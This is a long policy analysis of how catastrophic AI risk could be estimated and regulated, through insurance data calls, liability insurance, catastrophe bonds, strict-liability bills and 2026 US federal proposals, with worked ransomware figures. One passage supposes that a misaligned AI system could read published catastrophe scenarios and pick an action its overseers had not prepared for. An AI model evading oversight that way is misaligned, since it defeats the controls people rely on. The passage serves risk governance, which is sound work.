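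Its research priorities include determining whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound, and how detailed a risk model should be for a given use. It also calls for benchmarks designed around specific scenarios, measures of quality borrowed from other industries, and experiments that test parts of a risk model. Before all this research is finished, regulators could already require developers to label each figure as a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound, and to defend the label.

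The participants also wanted a running record of the assumptions behind each input, the evidence for them and how confident the analysts are. SaferAI, for instance, left out improvements in defence partly because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If defenders caught up, a reviewer with such a record would know which estimates to revisit. Most participants thought updates should happen both on a schedule and after events such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result.

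Some existing methods already include much of this. SaferAI asks its experts for a range and their reasons with every figure, and PRA for AI has assessors document their assumptions and uncertainty. Berkeley's Bayesian network can represent different kinds of uncertainty separately. The European Union's code of practice is looser. Ziosi and colleagues note that it accepts either a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate", though it requires a safety margin.

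A range is useful only if the experts know how uncertain they are. Murray and colleagues checked whether their nine experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some may have been consistently too confident or too cautious. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. An average would hide such problems, so a regulator should ask for each expert's answers and reasons as well as the combined result.

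## Asking insurers to estimate the losses

A developer that estimates the risk of its own model has a stake in the answer. Some proposals would therefore give the job to insurers, which already estimate the cost of disasters and lose money when their estimates are badly wrong.

### The terrorism-insurance data call

One proposal copies an exercise that the US Treasury runs every year. American commercial insurance generally covered terrorism before the attacks of September 2001, which cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies. In 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the government share very large losses. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the government pays 80% of an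 insurer's losses above a deductible, and the programme covers insured losses of up to $100 billion a year.

Large terrorist attacks are too rare for insurers to learn their likely cost from past claims, so the Treasury asks about imaginary ones. It does this in an annual data call, an official demand that firms report specified figures:

1. The Treasury writes a detailed scenario and publishes it.
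2. Insurers calculate what they would owe under their current policies, and how much of that they, their reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government would each pay.
3. A private data company collects the answers and passes them on in aggregated or anonymised form.
4. The Treasury adds up the losses and reports to Congress every two years.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), the form for larger insurers, sets out the 2026 scenario. Terrorists seize a fully fuelled cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The blast hits eleven data centres and an electricity substation. At the same time, malware helps disable a large cloud provider across the United States, and service returns in four stages over a week. The form specifies the damage in detail.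 For example, every building within 100 metres is a total loss, and 40% of the insured workers in the blast zone die.

The insurers' answers add up to about $14.6 billion, almost nine-tenths of it from the cloud outage. The government would pay about $4.8 billion of this and recover it later through surcharges on commercial policies. But $14.6 billion may not be the cost of any single event, because the Treasury told each insurer to assume the failure of whichever cloud provider would cost it the most. The figure also excludes lawsuits, fines and uninsured losses.

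Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who want to adapt the data call to AI, put the response rate at 90% or more. The Treasury's estimates for 2026, weighted by premiums, are at least 99.7% for larger domestic insurers and at least 74.1% for small ones. Participation has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums. Small insurers don't have to answer the scenario question. Carpenter and colleagues report that the programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, excluding the time insurers spend on it. The Treasury estimates that a larger insurer needs about 90 hours to complete the whole form.

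The form has no question about how likely the attack is, so the answers give the severity of an event if it happens. The expected insured loss from the Ashburn attack would be $14.6 million a year if its annual chance were 1 in 1,000 and $146 million if it were 1 in 100, and the data call provides no basis for choosing between these figures.

The Treasury gets probabilities from commercial cyber-risk software rather than from insurers. It used the software to run 10,000 simulations of ransomware attacks through an email provider, applied to a set of policies based on those of 23 small insurers. Yearly losses had a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding $51.6 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding $1.7 billion. This is much closer to a complete risk estimate, but the probabilities come from the software company's assumptions.

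### A data call for AI catastrophes

Carpenter and colleagues propose that the US government set up a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk. Government staff would write scenarios, such as an AI-assisted attack on the financial system, and insurers would estimate the losses. The proposal does not include a draft law and would not require AI developers to estimate or file anything.

They expect the scenarios to be useful even without the figures, because someone who has to describe a disaster step by step may notice where it could be stopped. Think tanks such as RAND already run war games about losing control of AI, but these don't produce systematic estimates of the damage. Insurers have the statisticians and experience to produce such estimates. Government pressure also brings in many more firms than a voluntary exercise would. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had 57 underwriting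 firms in its 2023 scenario exercises, while the Treasury's 2017 data call involved more than 700 firms, by one estimate.

An AI catastrophe might be much larger than a plane crash in Virginia, and it might set off other disasters around the world. Carpenter and colleagues reply that many of the consequences would be familiar, since a blackout costs much the same whether or not AI caused it. They also point out that terrorism looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, yet the market for terrorism insurance is now thriving. The first reply is sound for a regional blackout but not for a worldwide cascade. The second omits how much that market depends on the government's promise to share the losses, and a data call alone would not provide such a promise.

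A bigger difficulty is that insurers report what they would have to pay, which can be far less than the total harm. The Geneva Association and IFTRIP (2026), two international insurance bodies, find significant gaps in cover for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear losses. For example, if an AI-assisted biological attack killed 10,000 people and cost the economy $200 billion, but most policies excluded it, insurers could truthfully report a loss of $5 billion. An AI data call would need separate questions about total economic damage and deaths, which insurers have less practice in estimating.

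The essay also cites a loss of more than $240 billion from an attack on nuclear power plants as an example of what the exercise can produce. In the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024), officials produced that figure in a separate analysis, using commercial models rather than insurers' answers. The insurers that year estimated their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at about $10.1 billion.

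The Treasury could probably try a first AI scenario without a new law, because Congress lets it collect information on any matter it considers appropriate to judging the programme. But the scenario would have to involve an act of terrorism. The statute covers acts by people trying to coerce the public or the government, so an AI system that escaped control on its own would not qualify. Even ordinary cyberattacks may not meet the requirement that an attack be violent or dangerous, according to the GAO, the congressional watchdog. In the Ashburn scenario, the Treasury avoided this problem by telling insurers to assume that the government had certified the attack as terrorism.

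### Imagining disasters, then pricing them

The theory behind the proposal comes from an earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past losses consider only the first group and are prone to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record.

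"Dark speculation" means imagining disasters that no one has imagined before and then estimating their risk. A public or private agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate both the probability and the cost. Unlike the Treasury's data call, this would produce a complete risk estimate. The agency combines the underwriters' estimates with losses from real events, publishes the story and the new total, and starts on another story.

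The paper's formal model treats catastrophes as sudden jumps in losses that arrive at random. For each kind of catastrophe k, λₖ is the expected number of events a year and ξₖ is the average loss from one, so the expected yearly loss is λₖξₖ. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically still has some chance πₖ of noticing an imaginable catastrophe. Compared with someone who has followed the procedure, that analyst's estimate of the total is off by:

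Σ (πₖ − 1) λₖξₖ

Since πₖ is less than 1, the error is negative, meaning that the analyst underestimates the expected loss. This is the model's main result. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Kind of event | Events a year | Average loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud (already seen) | 5 | $10 million | $50 million |
| Attack on a regional power grid (imagined) | 0.01 | $10 billion | $100 million |
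| Collapse of a payments network (imagined) | 0.002 | $100 billion | $200 million |

Someone who works through all three estimates losses of $350 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing each imagined event counts, on average, only $60 million of the $300 million these events contribute, for a total of $110 million. The error is (0.2 − 1) × $300 million, or −$240 million. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary from year to year, because the missing events are rare and very large.

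Nobody can check the underwriters' figures against a real catastrophe, so Carpenter and colleagues add random error to the losses in their model. If errors in either direction are equally likely and equally large, the average stays right and the spread grows. Three underwriters who estimate the loss from the grid attack at $4 billion, $10 billion and $16 billion still average $10 billion, while an analyst who left out the attack would in effect have counted its loss as zero. In the later essay, Carpenter and colleagues add that a story of a catastrophe can prompt countermeasures even when its estimated loss is wrong.

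That argument is a convincing reason to do the exercise, but a less convincing reason to trust the total. As with SaferAI's simulated experts, averaging wouldn't correct a mistake that all three underwriters shared. The model's errors also affect only the size of the loss, not its probability. A probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 would cut the expected loss from the grid attack tenfold, and underwriters have much less evidence about the probability than about the damage. The main result compares the unspeculative analyst with the procedure's own estimate, not with the true risk, so it can't show that the procedure's figures are accurate.

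Carpenter and colleagues consider the opposite danger, that vivid stories will frighten people into banning useful technology. They think the remedy is to keep the storytellers and underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can read an alarming story calmly and give it a tiny probability. The paper concedes that if the underwriters are frightened too, an analyst who ignored the story could end up closer to the truth. The essay claims that the Treasury's exercise has the same restraint, but insurers in that exercise never judge whether a scenario is plausible. An AI data call would have to include a request for a probability to gain this benefit.

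The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently, which matters more for the worst year than for the average one. In the example, the chance that the grid attack and the payments collapse both happen in a given year is about 1 in 50,000 if they are independent. If the payments network collapsed only during a grid attack, the chance would be about 1 in 500. The expected loss would still be $350 million a year, but a year with $110 billion in losses would be a hundred times as likely. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real disasters cluster and cascade, and say their model could be changed to allow for this.

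Publishing the stories is also risky. Criminals might learn from them, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions its overseers had prepared for and choose one they hadn't imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the stories secret, though outsiders couldn't then criticise them.

### A premium as an estimate

An insurer that answers a data call loses nothing if its estimate is wrong. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants insurers to risk their own money on their estimates. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he objects to bills that would let developers choose and pay private organisations to certify their safety. Credit-rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, and competition for clients made them lenient. Weil would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would then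 lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the customer if it charged too much.

An insurer's premium reflects its estimate of the losses, but outsiders can't easily work out that estimate from the premium. Suppose an insurer charges $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover and needs $5 million of that for costs and profit. It then expects to pay about $15 million a year in claims. This could mean a 1.5% chance of a $1 billion loss or a 15% chance of a $100 million loss, and only the first would be catastrophic under most definitions. Some of the premium may also be an extra charge for uncertainty.

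Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. Weil answers that they need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover, and that they insured satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a loss history. They could base the price on a model's training compute, its test results and how widely the developer deploys it, and charge more when these are hard to assess. This penalty for opacity seems a real advantage over a filing that a regulator may never read closely. But the nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because insurers never had to price the worst accident. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped each plant's liability.

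Weil says a premium reflects only the losses the insurer could pay. If a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, its expected cost to society is $100 million a year. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion expects to lose only $100,000 a year from it, so the catastrophe hardly affects the premium. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 160 times the yearly cap of the terrorism programme.

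For this reason Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Of the proposals in this section, this comes closest to a compulsory risk estimate, although the insurer rather than the developer would disclose it, and Weil doesn't say that it must contain a probability. For losses too large for insurers to cover, he suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damage from a catastrophe that any of them causes. American reactor owners already have such an arrangement. If the damage from an accident exceeds a plant's $500 million of private insurance, the owners of all 94 reactors contribute, bringing the total to about $16 billion, but there are far fewer frontier developers to share the cost.

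Correlated losses are a problem for insurers even when each one is affordable. Car insurance works because drivers don't all crash on the same day, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could produce claims from thousands of businesses in many countries within hours. An insurer would have to hold enough capital to pay all those claims at once, and the premium would reflect the cost of that capital as well as the expected claims. Cyber insurance has the same difficulty. In a comment to the Treasury, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that private reinsurance can't solve the cyber insurance market's structural problems and that the government should provide reinsurance itself.

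Capital markets might take on some of the largest losses. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which regulators could require as a condition of a licence. Investors put up money in advance, the developer pays them interest, and they lose the money if a defined catastrophe occurs. The interest rate would be easier to interpret than an insurance premium. If investors accept 4% a year above the safe rate on a bond that would lose all its value in a catastrophe, they presumably think the chance of that catastrophe is below about 4% a year. Because the money is already set aside, the payout doesn't depend on the investors staying solvent. However, the estimate covers only the event that the contract defines.

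Insurers might also refuse to offer cover at any price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how Iranian oil exports collapsed when tankers could no longer get the insurance that ports demanded. If AI insurance were compulsory, insurers' refusals could likewise amount to a ban. Weil accepts that some developers may have to slow down or change course because they can't afford the premium. But a refusal gives the regulator no figure, and the insurer may be refusing more because it knows too little to judge the risk than because the model is dangerous.

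### Strict liability without an estimate

A developer has little to insure if victims can't successfully sue it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comment that insurance gives companies a reason to measure risk more accurately but probably won't work without liability.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states published in July, would supply that liability. A frontier developer would have to pay for catastrophic harm caused by its model even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The bill sets the cut-off at any one of the following:

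- 100 deaths;
- 500 serious injuries or illnesses;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

The bill covers companies that have used more than 10^26 floating-point operations in a training run, though states could change that figure. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer that released a model for download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. It could not pass the cost on to its customers by contract or argue in court that the model had acted on its own.

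The bill does not require developers to estimate risk in advance, report to a regulator or buy insurance, so its effect on estimates would be indirect. A developer facing a possible $10 billion judgment has a good reason to work out how likely it is, but also a reason to keep the answer private. The bill leaves ordinary negligence claims in place, and a document showing that the company had expected a 1% chance of disaster could help the victims' lawyers.

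Strict liability also has the same limit that Weil identifies for insurers. A company worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, even if the catastrophe costs a hundred times more. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes harm too large for any insurer to cover, but the bill provides no fund or public backstop to pay for it.

The two proposals would work better together. Under negligence law, an insurer has to predict both whether a catastrophe will happen and whether a court will find the developer at fault. If it expects victims to prove fault half the time, its expected claims are half the harm it expects. Strict liability removes the question of fault, so the premium would follow the expected harm more closely, up to the limit of the policy. A legislature that wanted figures in advance could add Weil's insurance and disclosure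 duties to the institute's bill and require each disclosure to give the probability of every harm the bill lists.

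## Who receives the figures and what they trigger

A legislature that wants figures on catastrophic risk has to decide who estimates them, who receives them and what happens if they are too high. Researchers have given very different answers, most of which also differ from the federal oversight designs that American lawmakers were considering in 2026.

The most detailed of those designs is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that two representatives put forward in July. Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June, and a draft bill it was circulating in Congress leaked in October. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). None of the three published texts would require anyone to report the probability of a catastrophe, and press accounts of the leaked bill mention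 no such requirement.

| Proposal | Who estimates | What they estimate | Who sets the limit | Who receives the result | What follows if the risk is too high | Status of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues, June 2024 | Developer | Likelihood and severity of harm | Developer for now, ideally a regulator | The developer's own decision-makers | Stricter capability thresholds | Recommends |
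| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Developer | Whether each risk is below its limit | Regulator | Regulator | No permission | Would require; its limits are illustrations |
| Campos and colleagues, February 2025 | Developer | Yearly probability and severity of harm | Developer for now, ideally a regulator | Risk managers and the board | Stronger safeguards or a pause | Recommends |
| Raman and colleagues, 2025 | Developer | Mostly how much a model helps attackers | Government | Internal review board or regulator | The model counts as an intolerable risk | Recommends; its figures are illustrations |
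| Tegmark, 2025 | Several developers | Chance of losing control of superintelligence | Nobody | In effect, the public | Political pressure | Recommends |
| Russell, 2025 | Developer | Yearly chance of losing control | Regulator; he suggests 1 in 100 million | Regulator | No release | Would require |
| Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025 | Underwriters | Probability and cost of imagined catastrophes | Nobody | An agency, which publishes the total | Perhaps countermeasures | Recommends |
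| Touzet and colleagues, December 2025 | Developer, with an outside audit | Size and probability of harm | Regulator | Regulator | No certificate | Illustrates |
| Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026 | Insurers | Insured losses if a scenario happened | Nobody | Federal government | Perhaps countermeasures | Recommends, without a probability |
| Weil, 2026 | Insurers | Expected claims | Nobody | Developers, as a premium; insurers also disclose their assessments | A higher premium or no cover | Would require insurance and disclosure, but not necessarily a probability |
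| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developer, then an outside evaluator | Risk that remains after safeguards | Nobody; the test is "significant" risk | The public and a government agency | Fines or a ban on new deployments | Would require an assessment, but no number |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed assessor | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Congress, through that test | Commerce Department and developer; the public sees a redacted version | Corrective action, or suspension in an emergency | Would require an assessment, but no number |
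| ARI, 2026 | Developer and government examiners | Model behaviour and test results | Government | Government; the public sees part | Penalties, or suspension in an emergency | Would require tests, but no probability |
| Leaked Anthropic bill, October 2026 | Registered evaluator | Whether a catastrophic risk is imminent | Congress, through a harm cut-off | Commerce Department | A court may block the model | No number in press accounts |

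### One estimate under a 1% limit

The invented ransomware estimate from an earlier section illustrates these differences. The yearly chance of at least one billion-dollar attack is 4.7% with a new model on sale and 2.0% without it, so the marginal risk is 2.7 percentage points. Suppose the limit is 1% a year.

If the limit covers the total risk, the developer can't meet it, because the risk is already 2.0% without the model. The regulator would have to refuse even a model that added nothing. If the limit covers the marginal risk, the developer can comply by making attacks fail more often. As planned, the release would raise the share of attacks that succeed from 0.5% to 0.8%. Suppose better safeguards bring it back to 0.5%, although criminals still make 300 attacks a year instead of 200. Since 2% of successful attacks cost more than $1 billion, the expected number of such attacks is:

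300 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.03 a year

That makes the total risk about 3.0% and the marginal risk 0.98 points.

| | Total risk | Marginal risk | 1% limit on total risk | 1-point limit on marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 2.0% | None | Over | Within |
| Release with planned safeguards | 4.7% | 2.7 points | Over | Over |
| Release with better safeguards | 3.0% | 0.98 points | Over | Just within |

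A marginal limit alone could let the total rise too far. If three developers in turn each released a model that added 0.98 percentage points, the total would go from 2.0% to 4.9%, higher than it would have been after the single release that the regulator refused. The regulator would therefore also need a cap on the total, set above today's 2.0%.

Under GovAI's approach, the 2.7 points would inform the company's board or managers without binding them. They could still release the model if it was below their capability thresholds, though a figure so far over the limit should make them ask whether those thresholds are too high. Under SaferAI's stricter February 2025 framework, the developer would have to improve its safeguards until the risk was within the limit, and pause if it couldn't.

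The proposal by Wasil and colleagues would block the release with planned safeguards, and so would a regulator that followed the outline by Touzet and colleagues. Better safeguards might not change the decision, because the central estimate of 0.98 points leaves almost no margin and the share of successful attacks that cost over $1 billion is very uncertain. If that share were 5% instead of 2%, the marginal risk would be 2.3 points even with the better safeguards. Given this uncertainty, a developer that has to demonstrate compliance would probably fail to do so.

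Weil's insurance would put a price on the risk instead. The planned release adds 0.028 expected billion-dollar attacks a year, so an insurer that had to pay up to $1 billion for each would expect about $28 million a year in extra claims, or $10 million with better safeguards. A developer would therefore gain from the safeguards if they cost less than about $18 million a year, but it could also pay the higher premium and release the model unchanged. The calculation assumes that courts can tell which attacks the model caused, which may be hard because marginal risk is a difference between two totals and doesn't identify particular attacks.

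The other proposals would not use the 4.7% estimate for ransomware. An insurance data call doesn't collect estimates of how likely an attack is, and Berkeley's threshold for cyber operations concerns only what a model can do. Tegmark's and Russell's figures concern loss of control, not ransomware.

### What the American designs of 2026 require

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring a probability. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with the developer's size. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework that identifies its "risk thresholds". In the bill, that term means thresholds that show whether a model has a dangerous capability, so a developer could comply with capability thresholds alone. The developer must also send the Commerce Department a summary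 of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed assessor. The assessor judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. The assessor needs some view of the probability to apply this test, but doesn't have to write it down.

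The test also sets no upper limit on expected losses. In the ransomware example, the extra billion-dollar attacks add at least $28 million a year to expected losses. A model with $5 billion a year in benefits would pass easily, and would probably still pass if those attacks were ten times as frequent. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk.

Commerce could probably add a numeric estimate without a new law, because the bill requires it to set minimum requirements for assessments and allows it to add to the contents of each report. Applicants for a licence must explain their metrics and methods, so an assessor could voluntarily use quantitative risk models.

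An assessor would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it will respond. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and the order would take effect when the developer received it.

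Anthropic's June framework relies more on publication. Every six months, a developer would publish an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards in four areas, one of which is offensive cyber operations. Readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion from public information. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted report, could ask about the likelihood of a catastrophe, and would publish any disagreement. Under one enforcement option, a government agency could fine the developer or stop it from deploying more models if either assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

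The framework doesn't define "significant". A developer that estimated a marginal risk of 2.7 percentage points could call it low, and if the evaluator agreed, the agency might have no grounds to act. (One suggested protection against overreach would stop the agency from relying on its own risk assessment.) A legislature could fix this by defining "significant" as, say, more than one percentage point a year.

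Anthropic's head of federal affairs says the leaked bill translates the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But an evaluator's finding would have less force under the bill than under the framework. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to block a model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would have to make its own case, separate from the evaluator's. The court would defer to neither, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Critics complain that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

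A risk estimate could be evidence in such a case, but it would have no fixed consequence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised after the criticism to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws.

Under ARI's blueprint, the government would do most of the work, setting safety standards and examining developers itself. Developers would express their thresholds as model behaviour or test results, so the blueprint would not use a figure like the 4.7%. It would, however, require developers to report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated their AI research, including the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that people check. ARI wants these reports to be based on measures an auditor can verify, with the developers' own estimates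 only as a supplement. A drafter could likewise require developers to report the measured inputs to a catastrophic risk estimate, such as safeguard failure rates, alongside the estimate itself.

OpenAI's June blueprint would require models to be evaluated by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, but the centre could not block them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises this plan. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the evaluation would mean little unless the centre had enough staff.

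President Trump has unveiled a voluntary pact, the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the pact is only "morally binding" and relies largely on companies policing themselves. If a company promised a risk estimate under such a pact, the government would have little power to enforce that promise.

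### Harm cut-offs and probability limits

The FRONTIER Act and the leaked bill both concern events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. This cut-off specifies how bad an event must be but not how likely it may be, so it does not limit risk. TechSpot mocks the cut-off because an event that caused 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would fall below it. Any cut-off has that problem, and the lack of a limit on likelihood is a more important gap.

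Suppose one model has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing a $1.1 billion attack, and another has a 20% chance a year of causing a $900 million attack. Only the first could cause an event above the cut-off, but its expected loss is $11,000 a year, compared with $180 million for the second. A probability limit would exempt the first model if its risk was low enough. The legislature would need a lower cut-off or a separate limit for smaller harms to cover the second model.

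A probability limit needs a loss cut-off too, because the probability depends on which events count. In the ransomware example, 2% of successful attacks cost more than $1 billion. If 5% cost more than $500 million, halving the cut-off would raise the yearly risk from 4.7% to 11%, with no change to the model. A complete limit might prohibit a release that would raise the yearly chance of a single incident with losses above $1 billion by more than one percentage point.

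The bills describe the risks they cover with adjectives instead of a probability. The FRONTIER Act covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the leaked bill would let a court block a model only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent. A 2.7-point increase in a yearly risk could well be material, but it is harder to call imminent because the attack may never come and nobody can say when it would. A steady risk of this kind might therefore never meet the leaked bill's test, however large it was.

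The FRONTIER Act also reserves emergency orders for imminent risks, but it defines these as "present or impending" catastrophic risks. Under a literal reading, the risk must be present but the harm need not be, so a model that adds 2.7 points a year might qualify from the day of its release, though a court could read the definition more narrowly. ARI avoids this ambiguity by requiring substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, which makes its emergency power harder to use against a steady risk.

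The definition of harm can also exclude losses that a risk estimate includes. The FRONTIER Act counts only damage to or loss of property from a single incident. Much of the cost of a ransomware attack is lost business and recovery work, which may not qualify, and a thousand separate million-dollar attacks would not count. The bill also excludes information that people could already find in a similar form outside an AI model. Its baseline for that kind of help is therefore a world without AI, whereas the 2.7-point figure is relative to a world where rival models are still on sale.

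Disputes over definitions can last for years. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still unsettled. A drafter who wants comparable estimates should define harm in the law, or at least set a deadline for a regulator to define it.

### Who should receive the estimate

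A company's board can use an estimate before any other recipient, while the safeguards are still easy to change. Staff also have less reason to distort a figure that no regulator will see. But directors answer to shareholders who want the model released. Directors also see only their own company's estimates, so no board would notice the combined risk if three companies each released a model that added 0.98 points.

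Directors may also miss a doubtful assumption. If the developer in the example assumed that 0.7% of successful attacks cost over $1 billion, instead of 2%, it would report a marginal risk just under one point without improving its safeguards. An auditor who knew the ransomware business would be more likely to question that figure. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted developers to build at least the basic risk model, and outside evaluators to check, challenge or extend it with independent information. The workshop's report adds that an organisation should not help a developer with its risk model and later audit the same work.

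The auditor also needs to be able to deliver bad news without losing the client. The FRONTIER Act would license assessors and require them to disclose their funding sources. Under the leaked bill, assessors could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Anthropic's June framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. ARI proposes routing all fees through a regulator-run fund.

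Liability could also keep auditors careful. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they had committed wilful misconduct. ARI opposes such protection once public safety depends mainly on private assessors. This seems right for numeric estimates, because a protected assessor who approved a careless figure would risk little more than its licence.

Only a regulator can compare all the developers' estimates, notice that one assumed 0.7% where another assumed 2%, and enforce a cap on the total. It can also stop a release, but that power gives developers a reason to report low figures. The workshop's participants suggested legal protection for people who disclose a danger before a fix exists, and ARI's proposal would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. Such rules help when developers mainly fear a lawsuit or a fine, but much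 less when the figure itself determines whether they may sell the model.

One response is to send sensitive information to a body other than the regulator. The participants pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. A similar body for AI could collect data on incidents and attacks, which would improve everyone's estimates, but it could not replace the regulator where a limit is binding. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* predicts that risk models used for binding limits will have to be simpler and easier to repeat than those a company uses to explore its risks.

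An insurer has its own reason to correct a figure that is too low, because it pays the claims. But it does not pay for losses above its policy limit, so it is more useful as a second source of estimates than as the only recipient of the figures.

Publication lets independent experts check the reasoning and lets voters and customers compare companies. Tegmark's political pressure could hardly work without it. But criminals could use a published full risk model to learn which stage of an attack an AI model makes easiest and which safeguards fail most often. The workshop's participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the main findings and trusted technical bodies get the details. They thought a risk model's structure is often more useful to share than its exact values, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere.

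For the ransomware estimate, the developer could publish the 4.7% and the 2.7 points with their ranges, the harm they cover, the baseline and a list of the factors behind them. The auditor and regulator would also see each expert's answers and the evidence for the 2%. Only people with security clearance would see the steps of the attack. The FRONTIER Act has a similar arrangement for assessment reports. The developer publishes a redacted version and explains each kind of redaction, federal officials can see the full text, and the Commerce Department reviews redactions that officials consider too broad. The Act allows redactions to protect trade secrets and safeguards, so a legislature that wanted a public number would have to prohibit developers from redacting it.

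Somebody would still have to combine estimates from several developers and explain them to the public. The workshop's participants considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together independent models. They also noted that governments have pressured the panel and that its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate was changing. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to prefer a low figure. Publishing each developer's estimate next to the combined one would make it easier to see whether anyone had softened the summary.
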